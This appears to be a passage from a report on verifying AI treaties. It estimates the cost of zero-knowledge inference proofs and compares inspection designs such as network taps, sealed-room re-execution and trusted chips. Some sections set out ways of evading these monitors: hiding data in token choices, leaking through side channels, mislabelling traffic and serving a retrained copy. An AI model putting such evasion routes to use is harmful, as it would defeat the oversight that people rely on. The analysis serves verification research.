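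## Cost estimates: what frontier-scale inspection would take

No published benchmark covers a model as large as the ones a treaty would probably target, so any hardware estimate has to scale up from smaller runs. The simplest formula assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the text:

GPU time = c × active parameters × tokens.

FlashProve's batch of 24 requests took 223 seconds on one H100, with 1,024 tokens per request and 16.15 billion active parameters. That gives

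c = 223 s / (24 × 1,024 × 16.15 × 10⁹) = 0.56 × 10⁻¹² s,

or 0.56 picoseconds. For 16.15 billion active parameters the formula returns 0.009 seconds per token, which is the reported 110 tokens per second. This only confirms the arithmetic, since c comes from the same run. Attestable's 31-billion-parameter model offers a better test: the formula predicts 58 tokens per second, and Xia and colleagues list the company's own figure as 53.

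A model with 100 billion active parameters would take 0.056 seconds per token, or about 18 tokens per second. The 100 billion is a guess, because leading companies rarely publish their models' sizes.

The formula may overestimate proving time for large models. Sumcheck proves matrix products with little computation, so much of the prover's work depends on how many intermediate values each token produces. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the number of these values. FlashProve's published times are consistent with about 51 seconds of fixed work per batch plus 7.2 seconds per request. This predicts 510 seconds for a batch of 64, and the measured time was roughly 530. If the fixed part grew with the number of weights and the per-request part grew only with the width, the hypothetical model would take about 0.03 seconds per token instead of 0.056.

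### Proving everything

A provider that handled 10¹⁵ tokens a month would need 5.6 × 10¹³ H100-seconds of proving, or about 21 million H100s running all month.

Actual traffic is already higher. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that customers send nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's model APIs, which connect other companies' software to its models. At 0.056 seconds per token, proving all of it would take about 30 million H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 21 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Much of this traffic probably goes to models with fewer than 100 billion active parameters, which would lower the figure. Including the Gemini app's more than one billion users would presumably raise it.

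API traffic also grew by 40 percent in three months. If it kept growing at that rate, it would almost quadruple in a year, and provers would have to become almost four times as fast to keep the number of chips at 30 million.

### Proving a sample

Proving 300 sampled replies of 1,024 tokens takes

300 × 1,024 × 0.056 s = 17,200 s,

or about five GPU-hours a day. One H100 could do it before lunch. Since the sample does not grow with traffic, five hours would be enough for Google's API as well as for a small ministry's chatbot.

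More demanding audits would still need only modest hardware. A separate sample of 300 for each of forty data centres would require 12,000 proofs, which would take eight H100s a day. Finding an undeclared share of 0.01 percent would require about 30,000 proofs, which would take twenty H100s a day.

Solberg estimates that a *Sable* proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents if the prover handles four texts together, assuming the graphics card rents for $2.50 an hour. If an H100 rented for the same price, the daily sample of 300 would cost about $12, and proving all of Google's API traffic would cost $1.8 billion a day.

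A state that thinks in terms of its existing chips can use a simpler rule:

extra hardware = proving overhead × audited share.

At an overhead of 80 times, which is within FlashProve's range, proving 1 percent of traffic would take 80 percent as many chips as serving all of it, so a fleet of 10,000 chips would need 8,000 more. A state willing to add 5 percent to its fleet could prove about one reply in 1,600. Because FlashProve's overhead is relative to prefill, a service that generates long replies would need proportionally fewer extra chips.

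The rule leaves out the work of making the served model provable, which may take far more chips than the proofs themselves. Switching a fleet of 10,000 chips from FP8 to *Sable*'s integer model would require about 7,200 more chips to serve the same traffic. Those extra chips would run all day even if the inspector picked only a few replies, while the 300 proofs for the hypothetical model would occupy a fifth of one chip. Song's design needs no integer model, but recording the intermediate values would still take roughly 100 to 1,500 more chips if large models slowed down as much as the small one Song tested. A state negotiating over inspection costs should therefore worry more about how much a design slows down serving than about how quickly it produces proofs.

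### Long texts and hidden reasoning

FlashProve's value for c comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, where attention is a small part of the work, but attention grows with the square of the length. *Sable*'s three times for Qwen2.5-32B are enough to separate it out. With n as the length in units of 4,096 tokens, the proving time in seconds for a single text is

39 + 41.5n + 12n².

The formula for the time to prove one text is 39 + 41.5n + 12n² seconds, where n is the text's length in units of 4,096 tokens. The 39 seconds are work that does not depend on the text, and 12n² is attention. One text of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds. Four such texts in one proof share the fixed work and take 39 + 166 + 48 = 253 seconds, while a single text of 16,384 tokens takes 39 + 166 + 192 = 397 seconds. The formula has three unknowns fitted to three measurements, so the match proves little by itself. But attention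 accounts for 48 percent of the longest proof in the formula, which agrees with Solberg's separate description of it as about half.

| Length of text | Time on *Sable*'s card | Share spent on attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s (measured) | 13% |
| 16,384 tokens | 398 s (measured) | 48% |
| 32,768 tokens | 19 minutes | 67% |
| 131,072 tokens | 3.8 hours | 90% |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 9 days | 99% |

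The last three rows are extrapolations, and *Sable* runs out of memory before it reaches any of them.

Hidden reasoning makes long texts common. A user may send 1,000 tokens and get 200 back, but if the model wrote 31,500 tokens of reasoning in between, the proof has to cover those too. The prover could split the text into 1,024-token pieces to fit FlashProve, but because each token depends on everything before it, the prover would also have to prove what each piece carries over from the earlier ones.

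Serving long texts takes more work too, and *Sable*'s overhead relative to its own serving engine falls from 50 at 4,096 tokens to 41 at 16,384. The rule of multiplying overhead by audited share may therefore lose less accuracy on long texts than the formula for GPU time does, although nobody has tested it beyond 16,384 tokens.

Some of the growth is avoidable. Solberg notes that in certain current models, most layers attend to only a limited window of text, which would remove most of the pairs. Song describes a way to commit to the stored attention data that makes the attention part of the proof grow more than a hundred times more slowly with length. Song has proved only short replies so far, so the savings on long ones are a projection. Sampling pieces of the computation could also help, since the number of samples does not depend on the text's length.

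### Memory, commitments, storage and checking

If the hypothetical model has 25 weights for each active one, like Llama 4 Maverick, it has 2.5 trillion weights in total. The formula doesn't include this total, but other parts of the system depend on it.

**Host memory.** FlashProve's prover needs about 260 GB of host memory, most of it for Maverick's 4-bit weights. Scaled proportionally, the larger model's weights would take about 1.4 TB, which would require a large but not unusual server.

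**Memory on the chip** limits how long a text the prover can handle. *Sable* uses 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384. If memory use keeps growing linearly, 32,768 tokens would need about 118 GiB, which is too much for *Sable*'s 96 GB card but would fit on some chips now on sale. A text of 131,072 tokens would need about 400 GiB, so the prover would have to spread each layer over several chips or process it in smaller parts.

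**Committing to the weights.** Scaling up from FlashProve's 39 minutes for Maverick, committing to 2.5 trillion weights would take about four hours, so one machine could commit to forty such models in a week. Song's one-time setup proof would take much longer. It is estimated to take four weeks on a consumer card for a model of Maverick's size, which scales to almost six months for 2.5 trillion weights. A closed model in *Sable* would also need a one-time proof that every committed weight lies in the permitted range. For Qwen2.5-32B, this would require 33 billion lookups, less than 5 percent of the number in one 16,384-token proof. Solberg has not built this range proof.

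**Storage.** At 18.8 MB per proof, 300 FlashProve proofs a day add up to about 2 TB a year, so a ten-year archive would fit on a few hard drives. Proofs for all of Google's API traffic, split into 1,024-token requests, would take up about 850,000 TB a day.

Checking the daily sample with FlashProve takes less than two core-hours. Checking everything would keep about 11 million cores busy, so the inspector would need her own data centre. Better software should speed up checking. *Sable* takes 19 seconds to check a 4,096-token proof, but only 1.3 of those seconds are spent in compiled code, and Solberg expects a fully compiled checker to need a few seconds. The work of checking also grows more slowly with the number of tokens than the work of proving. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the prover's table of intermediate values grows 5.4-fold, while the checker's hashing grows only 2.2-fold.

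### How wide the range is

The table estimates the proving time for 300 replies a day under four sets of assumptions. The low case uses 0.03 seconds per token, the figure if the hypothetical model differed from Maverick only in being wider. The high case assumes 300 billion active parameters and doubles c, because Xia and colleagues needed almost twice the published time when they ran zkLLM themselves. The factors for long texts come from *Sable*'s attention measurements, which were made on a different card. In Solberg's own hardware model, that card performs about as well as an H100 for this work.

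| Case | Seconds per token, short text | Length of text | Factor for attention | H100-hours per day | H100s busy all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.03 | 1,024 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Central | 0.056 | 1,024 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Central, with long reasoning | 0.056 | 32,768 | 3.1 | 470 | 20 |
| High | 0.33 | 131,072 | 9.6 | 35,000 | 1,400 |

The high case is about 13,000 times the low one. Text length accounts for a factor of roughly 1,200, while model size and prover speed together account for only 11. An estimate for a real treaty should therefore start from the distribution of text lengths in the data centres concerned, which is easier to learn than the size of a secret model. Even 1,400 chips would be 1.4 percent of a site with 100,000. The problem with the high case is the wait, since a single proof would take almost five days on one H100. Also, no published prover handles texts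 that long.

Full proving of Google's API traffic at the same speeds would take between 16 million and 180 million H100s, without allowing for long texts. No plausible assumptions make that practical today.

Proving each reply separately instead of in batches would raise the central estimate from five GPU-hours to thirty. Using *Sable* for a mixture-of-experts model could make a similar difference.

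### What faster chips would change

Chips with more memory would let a prover handle longer text, and faster chips would speed up long proofs. Both would help with sampled audits of reasoning models, where the time per proof could fall from five days to a few hours if the prover could also split the work across many chips. A proof that does not fit in memory cannot run at any speed, so a state buying hardware for this purpose should consider memory before speed.

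Faster chips would do much less for full proving, because they also make serving faster. They lower the overhead only if exact field arithmetic speeds up more than low-precision matrix multiplication, and AI chip makers mostly work on the latter. To prove every reply with one tenth more hardware, a state would need an overhead of 0.1, about 800 times lower than FlashProve's. Solberg's cost model suggests that better-tuned software could make *Sable* 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast. New proof methods have brought larger gains. The step from zkLLM to the systems of late 2026 brought a 40- to 60-fold gain, though part of that came from newer chips. Another gain of that size, achieved without better hardware, would lower the overhead to about 1.3 to 2, so proving every reply would take two or three times as many chips in total as serving alone.

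A faster prover would also make more precise integer models practical, such as Solberg's variant with 12-bit queries and keys. It would not affect whether the tolerance in Song's design would let a lightly retrained model pass, or whether the state left replies out of the log before the inspector drew her sample.

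## Inspection designs: where such proofs would fit

A random sample of replies is only as reliable as the log it is drawn from. Designers of AI inspections have therefore worked more on capturing the log than on the proofs, and their proposals mostly leave zero-knowledge proofs for later.

### The proposals so far

Baker and colleagues, in their 2025 working paper for the research organisation RAND, describe six ways of checking an agreement:

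- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which copy the data that machines exchange
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by each state

Each approach is meant to detect violations independently, so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. Those that rely on staff and intelligence could start with little preparation. The technical ones need more research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably get around them.

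Zero-knowledge proofs are not among the six because, according to an appendix, proving takes about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model, and existing systems reveal the model's architecture. The computing estimate is too high because it treats zkLLM's 803-second proof as covering one token, when it covers 2,048 positions. If the model had generated all of them at the appendix's ordinary serving speed of 668 tokens per second, it would have taken about three seconds, so proving would have taken about 260 times as long. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as a stricter baseline. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to leave proofs out of a sampled audit of short texts, but FlashProve still reveals the model's architecture.

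*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes proofs as a tentative second plan. Under the first plan, network taps record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and computers in a sealed room inside the data centre rerun the corresponding work.

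Cankaya considers checks statistically useful once an inspectorate can run hundreds or thousands of them per audit period. FlashProve already reaches that rate for short texts. But Cankaya also wants proofs that hide the architecture and reproduce a chip's floating-point rounding exactly, and lists reproducing the rounding as an open problem.

In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss such methods. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* identifies proving which version of a model is running as a good first application, because current methods can handle it and AI companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting tampering by insiders. Many other approaches discussed at the workshop were not ready for use at scale.

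Anthropic, which has worked on such proofs, writes that they "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI develops. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation on it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Inference proofs would cover a small part of this. They could show that the replies an inspector samples came from approved models, but they would not reveal how fast a company was training its next model.

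No government appears to have adopted any of these inspection designs. The legislation is an outline, and the diplomatic progress with China that Amodei mentions is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Some of the equipment exists. Deutsche Börse, for example, taps its exchange network in Frankfurt with 60 commercial devices. A tap that two rival states could both accept is further off, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one, called a Secure Gateway Device, as a schematic design.

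### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose the state with forty registered models has a data centre that sends 10 million replies a day. The inspection could follow Cankaya's design through the random selection, then use a zero-knowledge proof instead of the sealed room.

The state first registers, in a declaration, a commitment for each model, along with the location of each data centre and the number of chips in it. Auditors run the safety tests on the weights behind each commitment. The inspector must trust the auditors to test only those weights, and the state must trust them not to leak the weights. Cankaya would also register scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. An inference proof covers only the model's own computation, so it would still verify if the model ran in an unregistered scaffold.

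The log starts at the optical fibre that connects a group of servers to the outside. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to the inspector's tap. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. A second splitter gives the state a copy of everything the tap sends, so the state can hash its own copy of the traffic and compare the results. The state also receives and re-emits the tap's outgoing signal, which removes any information hidden in its timing or in the light itself.

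The inspector has to trust a tap that her own side built, and the state can check the tap's output without trusting the tap. Both sides must inspect the splitters. The inspector must also be sure that no other cable leaves the servers, which is much harder to check than the splitters.

Both sides now hold the same hashes, and the inspector picks some at random. The tap doesn't record where one reply ends and the next begins, so the state supplies a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which reply or file. The inspector should draw from all the traffic, not just the hashes listed as replies, because a state could label an undeclared model's reply as a file download. Some of her picks will then be real file downloads, which an inference proof can't check. The state would need another kind of proof for those, or the sealed room.

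For a selected reply, the state runs its prover and sends the proof. The state must trust its own prover not to leak the weights, and the inspector must trust her checking program and the cryptography. The proof must also be about the text the tap recorded. In Solberg's version the inspector sees the prompt and the reply, which may be a stranger's private conversation. To hide them, the state would have to prove that the secret text hashes to the recorded value.

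Linking the proof to the tap's hash should add little work. A prompt and reply of 1,200 tokens take up about 5 kilobytes, which SHA-256 processes in roughly 80 steps, or 2 million constraints. If the tap hashed a megabyte of mixed traffic at a time, the link would need about 390 million constraints, which is still small compared with the rest of the proof. If the servers encrypted the traffic, the state would also have to prove the decryption. No published prover seems to include this link to a tap.

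The membership check is the easiest step. The inspector looks up the commitment on her list, or checks a proof that it is on the list without learning which entry it is. She needs to trust only that all parties hold the same list. A dishonest tap could hide data in timestamps, so the tap sends none. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives and use those times to determine which version of the list was in force.

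### When a proof is missing

A failed check is harder to deal with. If the state cannot produce the data behind a hash, Cankaya treats the challenge as failed outright. If it produces the data but no valid proof, the cause could be an undeclared model, a false entry in the manifest or a faulty memory chip.

The design assumes that the state wants to keep any cheating secret, so even a small chance of exposure deters it. Deterrence weakens if the state can blame every failure on a malfunction. But an inspectorate that treated every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

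Suppose a data centre serves an exact integer model, and a memory error changes one token in a 200-token reply. Rerunning the declared model over the finished text would usually show a mismatch only at that token, because the rerun predicts each later token from the text including the error. If an undeclared model had written the reply, the rerun would probably show several mismatches. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to run the weights, or the state has to prove a weaker statement that allows one mismatch. Negotiators of a treaty that relies on proofs may therefore still want a sealed room for disputes, with a computer from a third country as an extra check.

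Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in stages. The inspector first asks for an explanation, then concentrates her checks on the suspicious area, then asks for more access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, she could demand that the state switch off some of its machines during the investigation. They also cite advice from nuclear arms control to set up a standing commission of experts from both sides, which could settle technical disputes before they become political.

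### What the log leaves out

The state could pass every step of that inspection while running an undeclared model on machines whose traffic never reaches the tap. No proof about a reply can show that the tap covers every machine.

The taps have to catch everything that crosses the boundary around the servers, including data that leaks through radio waves or the power line instead of the cable. Cankaya considers keeping such leaks below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying out a 232 GB model would take about 59 years. But text is much smaller. A token from a vocabulary of 152,064 carries at most about 17 bits, so the same leak could carry five million tokens a day, or 25,000 replies of 200 tokens. A limit that protects against theft of the weights could therefore still allow a thousand important tasks a day, though the state would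 also have to get its prompts in.

A server can also hide messages inside permitted replies. MIRI points out that rounding noise gives the server choices that nobody can check, which it can use to encode data. In Song's simulated test, the tolerance allowed an average of 2.6 tokens at each step. If a server could choose freely among that many, each token could carry up to about 1.4 bits, and 10 million 200-token replies a day could carry about 340 megabytes. Real tolerances may be much tighter. An exact check removes the choices that come from rounding, which is a security argument for integer models and for bit-exact re-execution.

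Some undeclared work needs hardly any communication. A model that spent a month inside a cluster designing a better training method might send out only a few pages. To detect this, the inspector has to account for what the chips did as well as what they sent. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with the power the chips used and the time they took. These estimates are rough, and leaving 5 percent of the activity unexplained at a 100,000-chip site would miss the work of 5,000 chips, enough for what the RAND paper calls large-scale use.

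An inspector could also test whether the servers' memory has room for another model. Her device would fill the memory with random data, then request pieces from unpredictable positions, giving the servers too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

Visiting the declared chips would confirm that they are where the state says they are, but it would not reveal chips in undeclared buildings. To detect those, inspectors also need a list from the factories of every chip made and where it went. If the factories sent 100,000 chips to the state and inspectors can locate only 90,000, the state has to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in use are a problem because nobody tracked them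 this way. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Inspectors need site access to check what taps and inventories cannot establish by themselves: that the taps are on the right cables, that nobody has added another connection, and that the building has no hidden rooms, which is easiest to check during construction. Cankaya also assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and of the devices they touch. Accepting zero-knowledge proofs would therefore not allow a state to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

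### Three ways to check the reply

If a treaty already provides for taps, inventories and guards, there are three ways to check a sampled reply without giving the inspector the weights. The computing times for proofs and re-execution come from Anthropic's tests on Llama 4 Maverick.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware | Re-execution in a sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens | 48 minutes on one H100 | Very little | About 2 minutes of H100 time for three parties |
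| Main other expense | Serving a provable version of the model | Replacing chips that are not secure enough | Guarded rooms with three separate sets of machines |
| What the inspector must trust | Her checking program and the cryptography | The chip maker and the chip's defences | Her own side's computer in the room |
| What the state must trust | Its prover, and the cryptography for as long as the weights matter | The chip maker | The isolation of the room |
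| Where the weights go | Nowhere new | Nowhere new | Into machines that a rival controls |
| Readiness in late 2026 | Prototypes for short texts | On sale, but weak against a state | Methods tested, room not built |

The amount of computing hardly matters for any of them at 300 replies a day, but it does matter at the millions of workloads that Cankaya expects an inspectorate to screen daily. With FlashProve, a million requests a day would keep about 110 H100s busy, compared with four or five if three parties each reran the model.

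**Trusted hardware** is the most convenient option because the chip could sign every reply, not just a sample. The security company Irregular has published a design with Anthropic that uses such chips to protect model weights and users' data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. According to the workshop summary, current trusted hardware is typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

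The weakness is that the inspected state owns the chips. It can try to extract a chip's signing key in a laboratory and, if it succeeds, could sign a false statement about any model. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Fixing a flaw in the hardware itself could require replacing the chips, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

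Unlike either alternative, trusted chips could sign a record of everything they run, which would help with the coverage problem as well as with single replies. They are the best choice where both sides trust the chip maker and the operator is unlikely to attack its own hardware, such as when a company wants to assure its customers or a domestic regulator.

**Re-execution** is the most demanding design for the state, because the state's weights must enter a room that also contains the inspector's computer. Cankaya's design puts at least three computers in the room, one trusted by the state, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each computer reruns the sampled request, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

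The inspector's side may not be able to build a fast AI chip that it fully trusts. If so, it can run the heavy calculation on an untrusted chip and use a small, simple computer to compare the result with what the data centre served. The untrusted chip never receives the expected answer, so it can't fake a match.

A malicious computer in the room could still leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others. Leaking 232 GB of weights this way would take almost two trillion disagreements, but leaking a 256-bit password from a user's message would take only 256. The parties therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

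The checker also has to allow for rounding differences in the rerun. *DiFR* treats the comparison as a statistical test. The checker runs the declared model over the finished text with the declared number format, sampling settings and random seed, measures how far the served tokens depart from the rerun's predictions, and decides whether harmless noise explains the difference. A stricter threshold catches more substitutes but causes more false alarms. If one honest reply in 1,000 failed, an inspector who checked 300 a day would see a false alarm about every three days.

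A state could also bring the declared weights into the room while serving a lightly retrained copy outside, hoping the difference stayed within the threshold. Bit-exact re-execution prevents this by simulating the chip's rounding. MIRI's method needs the batch size and other details, such as the chip type, the software version and how the operator divided the model among chips. Cankaya has not yet optimised the simulator for speed. An expert interviewed for the RAND paper estimated the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000 times. At that rate, one party's 300 reruns would keep four or five chips busy all day, which is more than FlashProve needs.

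Re-execution avoids the main weaknesses of proofs because it works on the floating-point model that the data centre already serves, and on texts far longer than any published prover can handle. It can also enforce rules about how a model is used. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model, such as running a covert influence campaign, the hardest violation to detect. A computer in the room can check the reply for such use, but an inference proof would pass because the approved model did generate the text.

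Zero-knowledge proofs are the best choice when a state will not let its weights enter a rival's machine, however well it is guarded. They also give third countries better evidence, because accepting a verdict from the inspection room means trusting the people who ran it. However, archived proofs stay exposed to future attacks, while the room can leak only when the weights are in it.

Cankaya wants inspection equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. On a large site, generating proofs for a daily sample of short texts easily meets the 1 percent target. Serving *Sable*'s integer model instead of FP8 misses both targets by a wide margin, and recording the floating-point computation for Song's method might miss them too.

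Both of Cankaya's plans use the same taps and log, so the parties to a treaty would not have to choose permanently between them. They could begin with sealed rooms for longer replies and proofs for short ones, then switch the longer replies to proofs as provers improve. Cankaya stresses that later software can re-examine old records. A state that kept the data behind its hashes could therefore wait until next year to prove a reply it served today, provided it had already committed to the model.
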